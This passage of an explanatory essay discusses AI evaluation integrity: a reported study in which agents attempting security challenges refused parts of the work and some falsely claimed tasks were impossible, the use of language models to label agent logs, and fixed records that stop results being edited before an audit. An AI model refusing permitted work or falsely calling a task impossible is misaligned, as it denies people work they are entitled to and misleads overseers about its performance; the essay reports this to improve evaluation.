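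Dubois and colleagues describe an evaluation in which agents made 400 attempts at computer security challenges and scored unexpectedly low. The researchers read some of the logs and found that agents were refusing parts of the work. A keyword search missed many refusals because models phrase them differently, so the researchers had a language model sort the logs into four categories. Its labels matched a researcher's in 99.0% of 400 cases, but the categories were still incomplete. During the comparison, the researchers noticed that some agents had given up and claimed that the task was impossible, so they extended the definition of refusal to include this.

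Critics object that a language model that reads logs can make the same mistakes as the original check, so it needs a check of its own. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a log is much easier than completing a long task, and that people should validate the labels on a separate set of cases. This is reasonable, but it means the quality of the analysis depends on that validation. *Transect* (2026), which introduces a tool for analysing very long agent logs, acknowledges that its case study doesn't firmly establish that its judge models' labels are valid.

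### Why integrity checks are still worth having

Rechecks need a record that stays fixed. If the company could still edit its results after learning which 100 passes a person was going to read, it could correct the four errors in that sample. The person would then find none, and the estimated error rate would fall from 4% to zero, although about 30 errors would remain in the other 750 passes. To prevent this, the auditor should receive the root before drawing the sample.

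A fixed record also helps show who or what caused an error. If the reviewer finds a disclosure in a transcript marked "passed", the judge model may have missed it, the parser may have misread the reply, or an employee may have changed the result later. A matching root from September 14 rules out a change after that date. The stored reply then shows whether the parser or the judge model was at fault. Without the root, the company could blame an employee for the program's mistake, or the reverse.

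Even a false entry is more useful if nobody can change it. If a program stores "passed" when the provider's reply was FAIL, the entry still shows what the company claimed and when. If the provider's copy of the reply turns up a year later, a reviewer can compare it with the entry, which the company can't have quietly corrected in the meantime.
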